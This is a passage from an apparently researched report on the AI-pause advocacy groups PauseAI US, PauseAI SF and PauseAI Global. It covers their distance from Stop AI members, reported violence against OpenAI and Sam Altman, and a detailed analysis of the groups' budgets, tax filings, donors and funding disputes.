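Later events made Elmore's decision look prudent. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's San Francisco offices and murder people. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Reichstadter went to jail in December for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.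 Stop AI has since said that it removed both men in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

It would be unfair to assume all of this was already true in 2024. Nothing on record suggests that either man was advocating violence when Elmore expelled them, and Reichstadter's alleged offence was trespass of the kind he had always defended. Still, a group that asks members of Congress for meetings had good reason to keep its distance from people who expected to be arrested.

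### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. No court had ruled on the accusations when the press reported on his links to activist groups later that month.

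Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence, and it condemned the attack along with all violence, intimidation and harassment. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after getting a firm yes.

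Both organizations told Fortune that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. This is fair if a member is someone with a role, since Elmore said he got no further in PauseAI's onboarding. But PauseAI has used the word more loosely. In the team list that included Reichstadter, the onboarding team's job was to welcome "new members who join through Discord". By that standard, Moreno-Gama was a member, though not a very active one.

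Elmore also said that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organizing. Although the attack took place in San Francisco, nothing connects Moreno-Gama to PauseAI SF or its events.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic and has long criticized both groups, thought the denials missed the point. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring the campaigners' concerns could breed resentment and extremism. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued for continuing to protest because it gives people "something other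 than violence to do".

Weiss-Blatt's worry is reasonable, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might conclude that violence is justified. But 34 messages over two years are poor evidence that PauseAI led Moreno-Gama to that conclusion. The same warnings appeared in bestselling books and all over the internet, and PauseAI at least paired them with a rule against violence and a list of lawful things to do.

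## Money: budgets, tax filings and fundraising appeals

PauseAI SF publishes no accounts, and its money comes from PauseAI US. At first there was very little. In July 2023 Elmore was living on a gift from an individual donor, Greg Colbourn, that covered two months of her expenses. She asked for $85,000 in her Manifund proposal to cover six months. The budget included $50,000 for salary (about $10,000 of it for self-employment tax), $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events, supplies and fees, and a $15,000 buffer. She had also applied for funding elsewhere and started her GoFundMe. It is unclear how much any of these appeals raised, or who paid for her work until PauseAI US had an income.

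### The shortfall of November 2024

PauseAI US did little fundraising in its first months because it didn't need to. Then the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave PauseAI US nothing in its main funding round. This surprised Elmore, because PauseAI US had already received several of SFF's speculation grants, which come before the main round. PauseAI US had enough money to last until the end of December, and she appealed for $150,000 to keep it running until the middle of 2025.

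The request matched PauseAI US's budget. The group expected to spend $260,000 a year on salaries for three people, about $24,000 on operating costs such as insurance and bookkeeping, and between $7,500 and $15,000 on events. That makes $291,500 to $299,000 a year, so six months would cost just under $150,000. Salaries made up close to nine tenths of the total.

The appeal raised exactly $100,000, according to the list of gifts on PauseAI US's Manifund page. One donor gave $90,000, and the other eleven gifts totaled $10,000, which would have paid for less than two weeks of work. The large gift was a single Bitcoin, and the donor said that giving it this way avoided British capital gains tax and made the donation about 32% bigger. The donor also intended to give a similar amount to PauseAI Global. This was probably Colbourn again, since Elmore and another commenter mentioned a "Greg" in the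 same discussion, and Elmore described Greg as more pessimistic about AI than she was.

That autumn Elmore also sought money through a vote in which users of the Effective Altruism Forum decide how to divide a pot of donations among charities. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she told voters that her entry was for PauseAI US only. The group ranked well but just missed a share of the pot, though some people who had read the discussion donated separately. A year later she said that answering the forum's questions had been worth her time financially, though perhaps not compared with other things she could have done.

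### The 2024 tax filing

PauseAI US took in $288,319 in 2024, a figure that Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, checked against the organization's tax filing. It spent about $249,000, according to Lucidodata, a site that compiles data from nonprofits' tax forms. That left it with net assets of about $39,000, enough to cover less than two months of spending.

Much of the revenue came from the November appeal. Grantable, a database of grants reported in tax filings, lists one grant to PauseAI US, $100,000 in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit behind Manifund. This is the same money as the twelve gifts, including the Bitcoin. If PauseAI US counted all of it as 2024 income, the appeal brought in 35% of the year's revenue in the last few weeks of the year, and one person supplied almost a third.

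The $39,000 in net assets looks low, because PauseAI US had just raised $100,000 to spend in 2025. One possible reason is that it owed Elmore money. She had not received the salary due to her from before the organization was officially formed, and had forgone more pay when it couldn't afford her. She said the total would cover "many years" of her pledge to give away 10% of her income, so it was probably tens of thousands of dollars. If the accounts included this debt, PauseAI US would have had more cash than its net assets suggest. It may also have spent some of the new donations before the year ended.

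The unpaid salary could also explain why Lucidodata's summary of the tax filing lists five unpaid officers and board members for 2024 and no paid executives, although Elmore described herself as a salaried employee. The tax form covers the pay shown on an officer's annual wage statement, so it would omit wages that PauseAI US owed her but had not paid. But she wrote in November that she had already donated a considerable part of her salary back to the organization. If she drew any salary that year, unpaid wages can't be the whole explanation, and either the form or Lucidodata's summary is wrong. The listing doesn't show that volunteers ran PauseAI US, since salaries were by far its largest planned cost.

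### Larger budgets in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, Elmore was projecting a 2026 budget of $440,000, about 50% more than the plan from November 2024. She said this was in line with the previous year and involved no major upgrades. She hoped to raise $1 million in 2026, partly as a reserve and partly to hire beyond the existing staff of three. No tax filing for 2025 has been found to show what PauseAI US actually spent.

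The largest documented contribution since then is a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, which published it on 12 May 2026. The grant is for raising public awareness and building "community engagement for responsible AI development". It would cover five to six months of the $440,000 budget, but is a fifth of what Elmore wanted to raise. She had already named the institute and SFF among her funders. It isn't clear when SFF last gave, or how much.

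PauseAI US continued to make smaller appeals alongside the grants. On Every.org, it asked for $10,000 for a two-year license to software that would connect supporters to their representatives and record their calls. Staff were guiding people through the process step by step and tracking the calls in a Google form. Nine supporters had given $6,375. PauseAI US planned to spend $440,000 a year but evidently had little to spare, since it needed a separate appeal for this software.

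Once PauseAI US had its own charitable status, it moved its fundraising off the site Manifund to save on fees. A later notice on its Manifund page says that it no longer works with Manifund because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Manifund had handled more than a third of PauseAI US's 2024 revenue, although most of that came from one donor who could presumably give another way.

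### What reaches San Francisco

No budget, bank account or fundraising page for PauseAI SF has turned up. PauseAI US promises on its donation page to train and equip local leaders but mentions no allowance for their groups. Its 2024 budget had at most $15,000 for events nationwide. Even a third of that would have given San Francisco about $400 a month.

The group's known activities cost little. People buy their own drinks at the happy hour, and flyers are cheap. Manny's may have charged a venue fee for the book discussion, which PauseAI US or the volunteers would have had to pay. The group also benefits from the national organization's paid staff, who train its volunteers and set the campaigns they work on.

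According to PauseAI, PauseAI Global uses donations for small project grants, volunteer stipends and local and national chapters, among other things. PauseAI's undated list of achievements includes more than €40,000 in small grants. None of this money is known to have gone to San Francisco.

### PauseAI Global's finances

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI Global's total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at less than $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. That averages under $200,000 a year, less than PauseAI US spent in 2024 alone. The comparison is slightly unfair because some national groups, such as the French one, also have their own money.

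Longterm Wiki gives a higher figure for the Dutch foundation, €715,000 in donations up to December 2025. This is compatible with the lower figure, which counts money used rather than received, as the foundation still had several months' funds in June 2026. The foundation's own accounts would help, but no annual report has been found. PauseAI planned a first financial year from February 2024 to the end of 2025 and promised a report within six months.

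The two organizations also spent their money differently. When a donor asked in late 2024 which to support, Elmore recommended her own, admitting that she was biased. She pointed out that PauseAI US had three full-time employees and a dedicated lobbyist, while PauseAI Global had no full-time staff and Meindertsma was running it while also running a company. He wanted to pay volunteers stipends, and she wanted to hire employees to coordinate them. She thought PauseAI US was better run and would grow more easily, though she wanted both to be fully funded. She said they were separate legal entities mainly because PauseAI US lobbies and has to follow American law closely.

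Her description of PauseAI Global was soon out of date. In 2025 PauseAI advertised four paid posts, including leaders for its British and French chapters. It also kept the stipends, and that December it asked for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026.

Paying staff made the foundation more dependent on large donors. Fortune reported in April 2026 that the Future of Life Institute was the foundation's largest single funder. In June, da Rui and Fournes wrote that their money would run out in October. They needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and two annual conferences going, and about $1 million to expand as planned. Part of the larger sum would pay for a fundraising director, so that the organization would never again be "one grant away from closing".

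Soon afterwards Fournes reported news of a significant donation that should fund PauseAI Global for two more months, until about December 2026. If the money ran out anyway, volunteers would run the organization again. Fournes was still campaigning as chief executive in September, and no rescue or return to volunteers has been announced. The donation probably arrived, but it is unknown whether PauseAI Global has money for 2027.

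PauseAI UK depended on PauseAI Global, which funded it only until the end of June 2026, and the British group had no money to operate after that. In an appeal on Manifund, PauseAI UK reported that it had about three months of funds at its minimum spending and had raised around £13,000 from individuals over two months. PauseAI Global's shortage did not affect PauseAI US in the same way. There is no record of PauseAI Global ever paying the US group's costs, and Elmore said she had been the US group's only fundraiser.

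The two organizations are less separate when it comes to donors. The Future of Life Institute funds both, and the person who gave the Bitcoin wanted to support both. A donor put off by one may well refuse to give to the other.

### Why funders hold back

Elmore attributed SFF's 2024 decision to a conflict of interest. Tallinn has invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. Elmore said he left SFF's grant decisions to other people for this reason, and suggested that those people might favour the industry more than they realized. Another commenter said that many of the major funders in effective altruism had personal investments in companies trying to build AGI, and called on the community to sell those investments.

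One commenter disputed her account of SFF, saying that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on its grants and that his reasons for appointing others are mostly unrelated to his investments. This weakens her case without refuting it, since evaluators can lean towards an industry whoever appoints them. The speculation grants weaken it more, because SFF had already given PauseAI US this money before turning it down in the main round, and a general bias in favour of AI companies can't explain both decisions. Elmore promised to share SFF's feedback, but it has not appeared publicly.

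About a year later she went further and accused Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety work, of lying to her because it served Anthropic's interests. She wrote that in 2023 it had given her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a Pause or public advocacy. She offered no evidence about its motives. She also argued that people in AI safety avoid the Pause because they want to keep their reputation with, and access to, AI companies.

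Several readers suggested more ordinary explanations. One thought people disagreed about how well a Pause movement would work, how much safety research is possible inside AI companies and how likely catastrophe is. That reader also asked for figures on what PauseAI US had achieved and at what cost. Another pointed out that a rejection could mean anything from strong opposition to narrowly missing a funder's cut-off. Elmore replied that the disagreement went much deeper. She also objected to the suggestion that she was struggling to raise money, saying that PauseAI US did well for an organization at its stage and had more varied funding than most charities in effective altruism.

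The investments are real, and funders ought to disclose them. But Elmore's theory explains too little on its own, because the Future of Life Institute and SFF both belong to the AI safety world and both gave her money. Doubts about protest as a method probably matter more. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* wrote that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it included jokes by fictional characters. The commenter added that SFF had more or less told PauseAI Global that this was why it could not get money. If that is right, SFF must have adopted the rule after it gave PauseAI US its speculation grants, or applied it inconsistently.

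Elmore's public attacks on individuals may also be costing both organizations money. Another commenter said the break would not be petty if big funders disliked PauseAI US and didn't want to support PauseAI Global because of the association. If so, PauseAI Global had a financial motive for the break besides the one it stated. A third thought the break might finally drive away PauseAI US's donors and that the organization could close for lack of funds. Elmore has argued the opposite, that confronting people by name brings in donations and recruits. Both could be true if the attacks please small donors and alienate large ones. On the 2024 figures that would be a bad trade, since eleven ordinary gifts raised $10,000 in total and one donor gave $90,000.
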